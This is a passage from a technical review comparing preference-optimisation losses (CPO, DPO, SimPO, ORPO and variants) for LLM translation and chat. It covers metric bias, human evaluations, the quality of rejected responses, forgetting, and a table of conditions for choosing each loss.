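Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to select the preferred translations and to evaluate the trained model. CPO might therefore have taught ALMA to score higher on these metrics without making its translations better. Xu and colleagues offer several arguments against this explanation.

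To test for metric bias, Xu et al. retrained the model on pairs selected by a single metric. For translation out of English, pairs selected by KIWI-XXL alone gave 85.87 on KIWI-XXL and 93.97 on XCOMET, and pairs selected by XCOMET alone gave 85.43 and 94.09. Each model scored slightly higher on the metric used to select its training pairs. They also used BLEURT, a trained metric from outside the COMET family, and the score rose from 75.02 to 76.04. Finally, they argue that metric bias cannot be easy to exploit because SFT and DPO failed to raise the scores out of English with the same data. This argument is weak, because a loss that changes the model more can also exploit a bias more.

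*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies "metric interference", which occurs when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system and to evaluate it. In one experiment, a model wrote 20 translations of each sentence and one was selected using a metric. From English to Chinese, selecting by COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered chrF, which measures overlapping character sequences, from 43.23 to 39.75. Selecting by BLEURT distorted the COMET scores of individual sentences in a similar way, though less strongly. If a model trained on COMET-family choices gains on BLEURT, that gain is therefore only partly independent evidence that the model has improved.

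Pombal and colleagues class preference optimisation as an indirect form of interference and expect it to do less harm than selecting outputs directly. They tested another indirect form, using metrics to filter training data. Filtering improved scores on most metrics, but each source-only metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data that metric had selected. If CPO behaves similarly, metric bias explains part of the gain, but not all of it.

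The metrics may also share a weakness in judging fluency (whether the text reads naturally). According to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), the standard WMT test of metrics puts more weight on adequacy (whether the meaning is preserved) than on fluency. A large CometKiwi model, from the same family as KIWI-XXL, beat a version of the metric MetricX on that test but lost to it on a more balanced one. Preference pairs built with KIWI-XXL could therefore favour translations that preserve the meaning but read slightly unnaturally.

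### What human raters found

Xu and colleagues had four bilingual raters score 400 Chinese sentences translated into English, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each rater scored 100, without knowing which model had written which translation. The average score was 4.86 for ALMA-13B-LoRA and 5.16 for the new model, ALMA-13B-R. The new model's translation was better for 37.5% of sentences, worse for 22.2%, and tied for 40%.

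The human ratings are the best evidence that CPO improved the translations, but they cover only one direction. The largest gain on the source-only metrics and the large fall in BLEU both occurred when translating out of English. The raters also did not see translations from the SFT model, so their ratings do not show how much the contrast term added. From Chinese into English, SFT on the chosen translations had already raised KIWI-XXL from 74.41 to 76.03, compared with 77.17 for CPO.

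Agrawal and colleagues compared ALMA-13B-R with other systems. One professional linguist per translation direction rated five translations of each of 200 sentences on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.98 | 79.12 |
| Google Translate | 86.87 | 79.85 |
| TowerInstruct-13B | 86.53 | 69.12 |
| ALMA-13B-R | 84.96 | 66.02 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 83.32 | 68.66 |

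The differences in German were not statistically significant. ALMA-13B-R came last in translation from Chinese, 13 points behind GPT-4, although up to a quarter of the Chinese source sentences had problems. The ratings cast doubt on the CPO paper's claim that the model matches or exceeds GPT-4, but they don't contradict an improvement over ALMA-13B-LoRA, which was not in the comparison.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested how well metrics agree with the linguists. The average of XCOMET and KIWI-XXL, which Xu and colleagues used to label their pairs, correlated with the linguists' ratings at 0.29 for German and 0.38 for Chinese. The translation it scored highest was also the linguist's top choice, or tied for it, for 46% of German sentences and 47% of Chinese ones. Because of ties, a random pick would have matched for 26% and 39%. CPO's data pairs the best of three candidates with the worst,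 which is an easier judgement, but a dataset labelled this way must still contain many wrong or arbitrary labels.

The data may also be the main reason for the fall in BLEU. When Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct-7B with CPO on the ALMA-13B-R pairs, its translations became longer and its chrF score when translating out of English fell from 52.25 to 49.87. When they used the same loss on their own pairs, which came from up to six translation systems and included no human translations, the score rose to 52.95. In the ALMA-13B-R pairs, the chosen translation is often GPT-4's and is on average longer than the rejected one. The model seems to have learned this difference, as chat models do when one generator writes most of the chosen responses.

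### When the human translation is always chosen

In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) reran the experiment with the same starting model, source sentences, code and training settings. They confirmed that CPO raises the source-only metrics more than SFT does. In translation out of English, CPO also lowered chrF from 49.49 to 47.69, while SFT raised it to 50.28.

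They then took the chosen translation from the same source for every sentence. The rejected translation was one of the other two candidates and had to score lower than the chosen one on xCOMET-QE, their name for XCOMET used without a human translation. If neither scored lower, they dropped the sentence. The table gives xCOMET-QE scores on the WMT 2022 test set.

| Chosen translation | SFT, into English | CPO, into English | SFT, out of English | CPO, out of English |
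|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (start) | 87.80 | 87.80 | 91.91 | 91.91 |
| Highest-scoring of the three | 89.13 | 89.95 | 92.38 | 92.75 |
| Always ALMA's | 88.17 | 87.94 | 91.94 | 91.75 |
| Always GPT-4's | 89.81 | 89.69 | 91.96 | 90.50 |
| Always the human one | 88.04 | 81.95 | 92.35 | 86.97 |

When the human translation was always the preferred one, CPO lost almost 6 points on translation into English, while SFT on the same translations gained slightly. Imitating the human translations was therefore harmless, which suggests that the contrast term caused the drop. According to xCOMET-QE, every pair was labelled correctly, so filtering the pairs with that metric would not have prevented it.

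The pair weights may explain how this happened. A model usually assigns its own translation a much higher probability than a human one. Suppose both have 40 tokens, with average log-probabilities of −0.3 for the model's own and −1.0 for the human one. If the human translation is chosen, the policy margin is −28, and at a beta of 0.1 the reference-free weight is 0.94, compared with 0.5 at the start of DPO. Each such pair strongly trains the model away from its own way of writing, and no other pair counteracts this because the human translation is chosen every time. If ALMA's own translation is always chosen instead, the weight is only 0.06, which fits the tiny changes in that row. A DPO run on the human-chosen pairs would test this explanation, but the rerun compared only CPO and SFT.

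The same thing happened when chrF selected the pairs. chrF measures overlap with the human translation, so the human translation was always chosen. CPO then lowered chrF for translation into English from 58.53 to 45.32, although chrF was the metric it was supposed to improve. When the human translations were left out of the candidates, CPO raised chrF to 60.63.

For translation out of English, removing the human translations from the ordinary three-candidate data restored chrF to 50.67 but lowered the score on CometKiwi (the paper's name for KIWI-XXL) from 83.60 to 81.97, only 0.8 points above the starting model. About two thirds of the CometKiwi gain had therefore depended on the human translations. They may have taught the model something useful that overlap metrics miss, or that part of the gain may have been metric bias. We can't tell which without human ratings for this direction.

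### Candidates from the model itself

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by using only ALMA's own translations. They sampled 50 for each sentence, scored them with xCOMET-QE, and picked one that scored higher than the model's ordinary translation as the chosen output and one that scored lower as the rejected output. The first dataset they built this way had about the same average chosen and rejected scores as the three-candidate data.

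For translation out of English, training with CPO on these pairs raised CometKiwi from 81.17 to 82.91 and lowered chrF by 0.5 points instead of 1.8. Translations by one model share a style, so each pair contains fewer incidental differences for the contrast term to magnify.

With 50 samples, a developer can also choose how good the chosen and rejected translations should be. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built nine datasets by combining high, medium and low quality levels for each. The best result came from rejected translations that scored about 90% of the base model's average and chosen ones that scored about 105%. This combination reached 83.47 on CometKiwi for translation out of English, close to the three-candidate result, and kept chrF at 49.11.

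The optimum is specific to one model and one metric. A chosen score of 105% is not possible in every translation direction, because ALMA averages 96.3 from English to German on the test set, and 105% of that would exceed the scale's maximum of 100. More generally, the finding is that the chosen translation should be as good as possible and the rejected one moderately worse than the model's usual output.

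### Why rejected quality matters more here than in chat

In Pan and colleagues' chat experiments, changing the quality of the rejected response moved the AlpacaEval score by at most 12% of DPO's gain with the best pairs. In translation, however, damaging the rejected translations removed 85% of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL.

Pan and colleagues replaced one natural answer with another, whereas Xu and colleagues replaced natural translations with scrambled ones. The rerun is a fairer comparison. One of its nine datasets had very poor rejected translations, averaging 75.4 against 98.2 for the chosen ones. The model trained on it scored 90.9 on xCOMET-QE over all directions, compared with 89.9 for the starting model and 91.2 for the model trained on the best dataset. Poor rejected translations thus reduced the gain by roughly a quarter, which is more than in chat but far less than 85%.

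The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for the optimal policy suggests why translation is more sensitive than chat to the choice of rejected responses. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in regions where chosen responses are rare, the ratio of chosen to rejected shares hardly changes where chosen responses are common. Swapping one bad chat answer for another often changes only those rare regions. But a good, imperfect translation may differ from the chosen one by only a few words. If a scrambled sentence replaces it, the data no longer compares the wordings the model is choosing between.

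ALMA also has less room to improve by learning from the chosen translations. Its own translations already score above 90 in many directions, so most of what it still has to learn concerns small errors, which the rejected translations identify.

### X-ALMA and adaptive rejection

Haoran Xu, first author of the CPO paper, later led X-ALMA, which extends ALMA from 6 languages to 50. X-ALMA's preference data no longer relies on source-only metrics, because the evaluation uses them. In one part of the data, the human translation is always chosen over X-ALMA's own. In the other, which covers languages with plenty of training text, GPT-4o revises X-ALMA's translation and the revision is chosen over the original.

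The first part has the same structure as the pairs that damaged ALMA in the rerun, and ordinary CPO again did badly. The table shows results for translation from English into six languages, including Finnish, Japanese and Georgian. ORPO is another reference-free loss with an SFT term.

| Training after SFT | BLEU | COMET-22 | XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 |
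| DPO with an NLL term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 80.0 |
| SimPO | 0.0 | 16.7 | 1.5 |
| SimPO with an NLL term | 23.3 | 89.7 | 78.7 |
| ORPO | 23.0 | 85.8 | 75.9 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 79.9 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 |

DPO and SimPO stopped producing usable translations when trained without an NLL term. Once it was added, both kept the meaning largely intact, as CPO did, but none of the three methods clearly improved on SFT.

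Xu, Murray and colleagues attribute this to "over-rejection". The two translations in a pair may share most of their words, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of many tokens in the chosen one, and the model drifts into a different style. Their remedy, adaptive-rejection preference optimisation (ARPO), weakens the rejected side when the two translations look similar to the model:

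$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ARPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\tau\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

$$\tau=\min\big(e^{\eta z}-1,\;1\big),\qquad z=\left|\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right|$$

The constant $\eta$ is 1.5. When the average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.46 or more, $\tau$ is 1 and the loss is ordinary CPO.

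Suppose both translations have 40 tokens, with average log-probabilities per token of −0.4 for the chosen one and −0.5 for the rejected one. Then $z$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.16. In CPO, the pair weight at a beta of 0.1 is 0.40 on both sides. In ARPO, treating $\tau$ as a constant, it is 0.78 on the chosen side and 0.13 on the rejected side. For similar translations, ARPO therefore behaves much more like SFT than CPO does. Comparing ARPO with a CPO run that has a larger NLL coefficient would show whether adapting to each pair matters or a general shift towards SFT is enough.

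The similarity measure is also rough, because two completely different sentences can have the same average log-probability. ARPO still improved on SFT in all 98 translation directions according to COMET-22, though the average gains per language group were small, between 0.1 and 0.6 points.

### Post-edits from an older system

A translation company usually has a large stock of preference pairs from people correcting machine output. The raw output is the rejected translation and the corrected version, or post-edit, is the chosen one. When the company upgrades its model, the new model's translations may already be better than the old corrections. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, Amazon, September 2026) calls such pairs "stale preferences".

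The model was GPT-OSS, a general-purpose language model with 120 billion parameters, and its prompts included a style guide and a list of required terms. The post-edits corrected the output of older translation systems. In the 24,000 English-to-Hindi pairs, 55% of the post-edits were closer in wording to the old system's output and 24% were closer to GPT-OSS's. Most post-edits were worse overall than GPT-OSS's translations, but they still contained useful corrections of style and fluency.

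CPO's behaviour-cloning term would copy the old faults along with the corrections. StalePO instead tends to lower the probability of both translations, the rejected one more, and protects the model's own translation $y_b$, sampled before training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are DPO's implicit rewards with an added KL term, computed at every token. At the first step, the gradients of the first two terms with respect to $r_w$ cancel, so the loss pushes down only the rejected translation's reward. As the gap between the rewards widens, the second gradient shrinks and the loss starts to push down the chosen translation's reward too. The last term is active only when $y_b$ has become less probable than it was at the start of training.

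A Claude model checked each of the models' Hindi translations for seven kinds of error. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of translations that passed all seven checks.

| Method | Change in pass rate | BLEU against the post-edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.4 |
| SFT on the post-edits | +1.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 | 39.1 |
| StalePO without the token-level KL term | +7.4 | 41.0 |
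| StalePO | +14.9 | 36.4 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a gain of 13.8 points for StalePO. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points in the Claude model's scoring and 3.5 in the translators', mostly because the trained model left minor phrases untranslated. On unfiltered English-to-Turkish data, StalePO gained 4.6 points, but no human checked this result.

Dhaipule and colleagues say that only the full combination of mechanisms works, but the version without the token-level KL term achieved half the gain. They did not run CPO and treated SFT as its extreme case, so CPO's failure here is an inference. They also withhold the absolute pass rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

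In 2024, CPO was a way to bring a specialised 13-billion-parameter model up to the level of GPT-4. Amazon's pipeline is only one example of a different starting point, a much larger general model that already translates well and needs only certain kinds of correction. Dhaipule and colleagues still recommend imitating the chosen translation when it is better overall, and say that StalePO is not meant for that case. Before reusing old pairs, a developer can have translators compare a sample of the chosen translations with the current model's own. If the chosen translations are better only in style or terminology, CPO's behaviour-cloning term is likely to do harm.

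## Choosing between CPO, ORPO, SimPO and DPO

CPO, SimPO and ORPO all drop the reference model. CPO scores a response by the sum of its token log-probabilities, while SimPO and ORPO, which appeared a few months later in 2024, use the average per token. In tests on chat data, this difference has affected results more than dropping the reference model.

### How SimPO and ORPO replace the reference model

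Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that the training reward should match what guides generation, which is roughly the average log-probability of a response. DPO's implicit reward doesn't match it. Among the UltraFeedback training pairs that this reward ordered correctly after DPO, the policy still gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability in almost half. SimPO therefore uses the average itself as the reward:

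$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin that replaces the separate threshold the reference model provides for each pair. With $\beta$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 1, a pair's weight falls below 0.5 only once the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.5. At a difference of 0.5, the chosen response's typical token is 1.65 times as probable as the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy near its starting point.

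Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a weakness of SFT. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, and the log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones. ORPO adds a contrast term to SFT to counter this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right),\qquad p=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

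Here $p$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and $p/(1-p)$ is its odds. Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to run directly on a pretrained model, replacing both the SFT and preference stages. They set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. In ORPO, $\lambda$ multiplies the contrast term, while in CPO it multiplies the behaviour-cloning term.

### One pair under four losses

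Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 40. The policy gives them log-probabilities of −50 and −32, and the reference model gives them −56 and −33. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and CPO, and $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO. The last two columns cover only the contrast term.

| Loss | Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Ranked higher | Loss value | Pair weight |
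|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.60 | 0.10 | Chosen | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| CPO | −5.00 | −3.20 | Rejected | 1.95 | 0.86 |
| SimPO | −1.00 | −1.60 | Chosen | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| ORPO | 0.43 | −0.20 | Chosen | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Only CPO ranks the rejected response higher, because the chosen one is longer. SimPO and ORPO rank the chosen response first because its average log-probability per token is higher (−0.5 against −0.8). DPO does too, because the policy has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 6 and the rejected response's by only 1. SimPO still gives the pair a fairly high weight because the lead of 0.6 is below the target margin.

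If the labeller had preferred the short response, the pair's CPO weight would be only 0.14. CPO thus gives much more weight to pairs in which the better response is longer, which encourages long answers.

The example also shows how close ORPO is to SFT. At $\lambda$ = 0.1, the full loss raises the chosen response's average log-probability with a weight of 1.09 and lowers the rejected response's with a weight of 0.06.

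### Results on chat benchmarks

Meng and colleagues compared the losses on UltraFeedback prompts with four starting models. They trained the two SFT models on the original pairs. For each of the two Instruct models, they sampled five responses per prompt from the model itself and used PairRM, a small reward model, to pick the best and worst. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

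| Starting model | Before | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

Much stronger models have replaced all four, so these scores are now of historical interest, but they are still reused. Cho and colleagues' 2026 paper on GAPO lists identical DPO, CPO and SimPO scores for Mistral and Llama, so its figures are not an independent test. One CPO score is also uncertain. For the Llama SFT model, the original paper's main table gives 10.8 and its detailed table gives 12.3, apparently because the rows of three methods were mixed up.

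Meng and colleagues tuned the methods carefully but unevenly. They searched the learning rate separately for each method and tried three betas for DPO and CPO, four coefficients for ORPO, and two betas and six target margins for SimPO. However, they kept CPO's behaviour-cloning coefficient at 1, the value used for translation, although the chat experiments in the section on behaviour cloning suggest that a few hundredths works better. CPO may therefore be better than it looks here. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, it trailed DPO by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, compared with 3.0 to 11.4 here.

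Length explains much of why CPO scores below SimPO. SimPO without length normalisation is CPO's contrast term plus a target margin. Removing the normalisation lowered SimPO's scores with the two Mistral models from 21.5 to 11.9 and from 32.1 to 19.1, whereas setting the target margin to zero lowered them only to 16.8 and 30.9. With Mistral Instruct, CPO's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts were 48% longer than SimPO's. CPO also had the highest Arena-Hard score with that model (22.6, against 21.0 for SimPO and 16.3 for DPO), perhaps because Arena-Hard did not correct for length.

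*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) repeated the comparison with four Instruct models and a stronger reward model, ArmoRM.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.3 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 24.0 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 28.2 | 46.8 | 27.9 | 32.0 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 50.2 | 67.8 | 50.3 | 54.9 | 70.9 |
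| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 23.2 | 32.3 | 23.3 | 26.4 | 33.3 |

SimPO led again on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard it beat DPO with only two of the four models. CPO barely changed three of the models. The chosen responses in their preference data were their own best samples, so a strong behaviour-cloning term would mostly have trained them to write as they already did.

Meng and colleagues submitted a SimPO-trained Gemma 2 model to Chatbot Arena, where user votes placed it 25th, compared with 36th for the original model. This is some human evidence for SimPO, but it doesn't show that DPO would have done worse.

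### What remains after equal tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025; published at ICML 2026) is the most careful of these comparisons. It compares eight losses from the same SFT starting point, with at least six betas and four learning rates for each, but does not include CPO.

On summaries of Reddit posts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 91.2% of comparisons after DPO, 91.6% after SimPO and 90.2% after ORPO. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 19.0 on Arena-Hard after DPO, 21.5 after SimPO and 20.9 after ORPO, each plus or minus about 2 points. SimPO's large lead over DPO in the 2024 tables therefore depends partly on the set-up and tuning.

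The difference was clearer between losses that compare the two responses with each other and losses that raise or lower each response's score separately. The 8-billion-parameter models trained with the second kind scored 13.5 to 17.3 on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that these losses use some of the model's capacity to shift the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which does not improve the ranking. If they are right, CPO's behaviour-cloning term should have a similar drawback.

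Their experiments with ORPO support this. The ORPO in the comparison above was not the original method, because they had removed its SFT term and added a beta. They chose this version after the following test on Llama 3.1 8B, which used no beta:

| Starting point | Loss | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Original ORPO | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT model | Original ORPO | 13.4 | 7.7 |
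| SFT model | ORPO's contrast term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Running SFT first and then training on the contrast term alone worked much better than combining them. In the original ORPO experiments, $\lambda$ = 1 worked best and was the highest value tested, so a larger coefficient might have narrowed the gap.

The best choice also depended on the amount of SFT data. All the methods reached at least 95% of their full score when the SFT model had trained on about 10% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations. With only 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did best among the methods tested. Both use a reference model, which may help when the starting model is weak.

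### Forgetting, and the CPO-SimPO combination

The SFT term looks better on tasks that the preference data does not target. Meng and colleagues tested their models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 28.1 | 21.8 | 33.1 | 42.2 | 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
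| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 46.3 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 50.7 |

On average, SimPO lost 11 points and DPO lost 8, while CPO gained slightly and ORPO gained 2.5. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on AlpacaEval. CPO and ORPO may have avoided losses partly because they change the model less, which would also explain their weak chat scores.

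CPO-SimPO adds CPO's behaviour-cloning term to SimPO. Meng and colleagues tested this loss on Llama 3 8B Instruct under the name "SimPO with SFT". The term raised the GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 53.7 to 41.4. On the same data, CPO scored 67.8 on GSM8K and 34.1 on AlpacaEval, so CPO-SimPO falls between SimPO and CPO on both benchmarks.

Lowering the learning rate may be a better remedy. After users reported that the released SimPO model had become worse at mathematics, Meng and colleagues retrained it at different learning rates and tested it on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt.

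| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Halving the learning rate kept two thirds of the gain on AlpacaEval and nearly all of the model's mathematical performance. This was a better trade-off than adding the SFT term, although the two GSM8K tests are not directly comparable. With Gemma 2, SimPO did not lower GSM8K scores at any of three learning rates, so the risk of losing mathematical performance also depends on the starting model.

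### Tests of the loss against data quality

Testing which loss is most robust to poor data would mean training a model with each loss on clean and degraded versions of the same dataset. There is little evidence of this kind. In the closest experiment, Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM to judge the responses they had sampled from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Judge of the responses | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
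|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 40.3 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 44.7 |
| ArmoRM | 48.2 | 34.1 | 38.1 | 53.7 |
| Gain | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 9.0 |

Better judging improved results with every loss, and DPO's gain was larger than SimPO's original lead over it. CPO gained least and ORPO most, so the SFT term they share cannot explain how much a loss benefits. The experiment has two weaknesses. Changing the judge changes which responses are paired as well as how they are ranked, and Meng and colleagues also changed SimPO's beta and target margin for the new data.

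They conclude that better data makes the choice of loss less important. This is true of DPO and SimPO on the raw AlpacaEval win rate, where both reached 47.5. But the gap between the best and worst of the four losses grew from 16.2 to 19.6 points on the length-controlled score and hardly changed on Arena-Hard.

The pair weights suggest that SimPO is safer than CPO when some labels are wrong. In the earlier case, 20% of labels are wrong, the model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and every margin is 30 or −30. If all responses have 100 tokens, the margins are 0.3 or −0.3 per token. With $\beta$ = 2.5 and $\gamma$ = 1, SimPO gives a weight of 0.85 to pairs that the model ranks against the label and 0.56 to the rest. Mislabelled pairs then have 24% of the total weight at the start of training, compared with 46% under CPO's contrast term and 20% under DPO.

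Two papers measured how flipped preference labels affect SimPO or DPO, but neither tested CPO or ORPO. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, SimPO's score with Mistral fell from 29.3 to 26.2 with 10% of labels flipped and to 24.5 with 20%. Adding rDPO's noise correction to SimPO lowered the score on the original labels to 28.9, but raised it to 27.1 with 10% flipped and 25.8 with 20%, so corrections designed for DPO can also help a reference-free loss. Luo and colleagues compared DPO trained on flipped labels with DPO trained on the original ones. The version trained on flipped labels had a win rate of 45.9% with 10% flipped and 34.5% with 30%, where 50% would mean no harm. The two papers use different models and measures, so their results do not show whether DPO or SimPO is more robust.

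Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with ORPO on the original UltraFeedback and on a cleaned version of similar size. Cleaning raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 11.3 to 12.2, a difference within the margin of error, and the IFEval score from 61.6 to 66.2. They did not repeat the test with another loss.

Length bias is the only data fault with a direct comparison. Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to DPO. With the Mistral SFT model, whose preference data had a strong length bias, this raised the score from 15.1 to 21.0, almost level with SimPO. With Mistral Instruct, whose chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths, it lowered the score from 26.8 to 21.7. Length normalisation can therefore correct for length bias in the data, but it can lower scores when that bias is absent.

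### CPO for search queries

CPO has also been tried in search. Training a model to rank documents requires queries paired with relevant documents, and a language model can write the queries. *InPars+* (Krastev, Hamar and colleagues, 2025) used CPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write them. For each of 100,000 documents, the researchers compared a human query, one from a 70-billion-parameter model and one from the small model itself. They picked the best and the worst using a formula based on textual similarity to the document, much as translation metrics were used for ALMA.

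The ranking models trained on the resulting queries hardly improved. Their average nDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 1 how well relevant documents rank in the top ten, rose from 0.528 to 0.537. CPO lowered the score on three of the four test collections and doubled it on the fourth, from 0.126 to 0.253. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average rose from 0.600 to 0.604. The highest average, 0.622, came from CPO with a third kind of prompt, but Krastev and colleagues did not test the original model with that prompt.

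The scoring formula was probably part of the problem. The trained model sometimes copied the document instead of writing a query. In one example, the copy scored 99.6 out of 100 and the human query scored 36.1. Krastev and colleagues had capped scores in the training data to prevent copying, but this did not fully work. Training with a different preference loss would have used the same faulty scores.

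### Which loss for which conditions

When none of the conditions below clearly applies, DPO is a sensible default. It performs close to the alternatives when all are tuned equally, and researchers have tested it on noisy labels far more than they have tested CPO or ORPO. If resources allow a second round of training, SimPO is the next method to try, with a low learning rate and several target margins. The best ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.8 across SimPO's four original set-ups, so a single default is unlikely to work everywhere.

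| Condition | Loss to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too little memory for a reference model, and no way to store its log-probabilities beforehand | SimPO for chat, CPO for translation | Good but modest: SimPO used about 10% less memory and 20% less time than standard DPO |
| Many labels may be wrong | DPO with a noise correction | Moderate for the correction; the case against CPO rests mainly on its pair weights |
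| Labels are reliable and chat quality is the aim | SimPO | Moderate: it led in all eight AlpacaEval comparisons above, but the lead shrinks with equal tuning |
| Chosen responses are usually longer for no good reason | SimPO or length-normalised DPO | One comparison with Mistral 7B |
| Chosen responses are clearly better than the model's own, and outputs are short | CPO | Good for translation, weak elsewhere |
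| Chosen responses are no better than the model's own | DPO, without an SFT term | Good: the delta-learning experiments |
| The model must not lose mathematics or other skills | Any loss at a lower learning rate, then CPO or ORPO | Moderate: GSM8K results for four models, and learning-rate tests on two |
| The starting model has had very little SFT | DPO, or more SFT first | One experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues |
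| There is time for only one training stage | ORPO | Weak: it works, but separate stages scored much higher |
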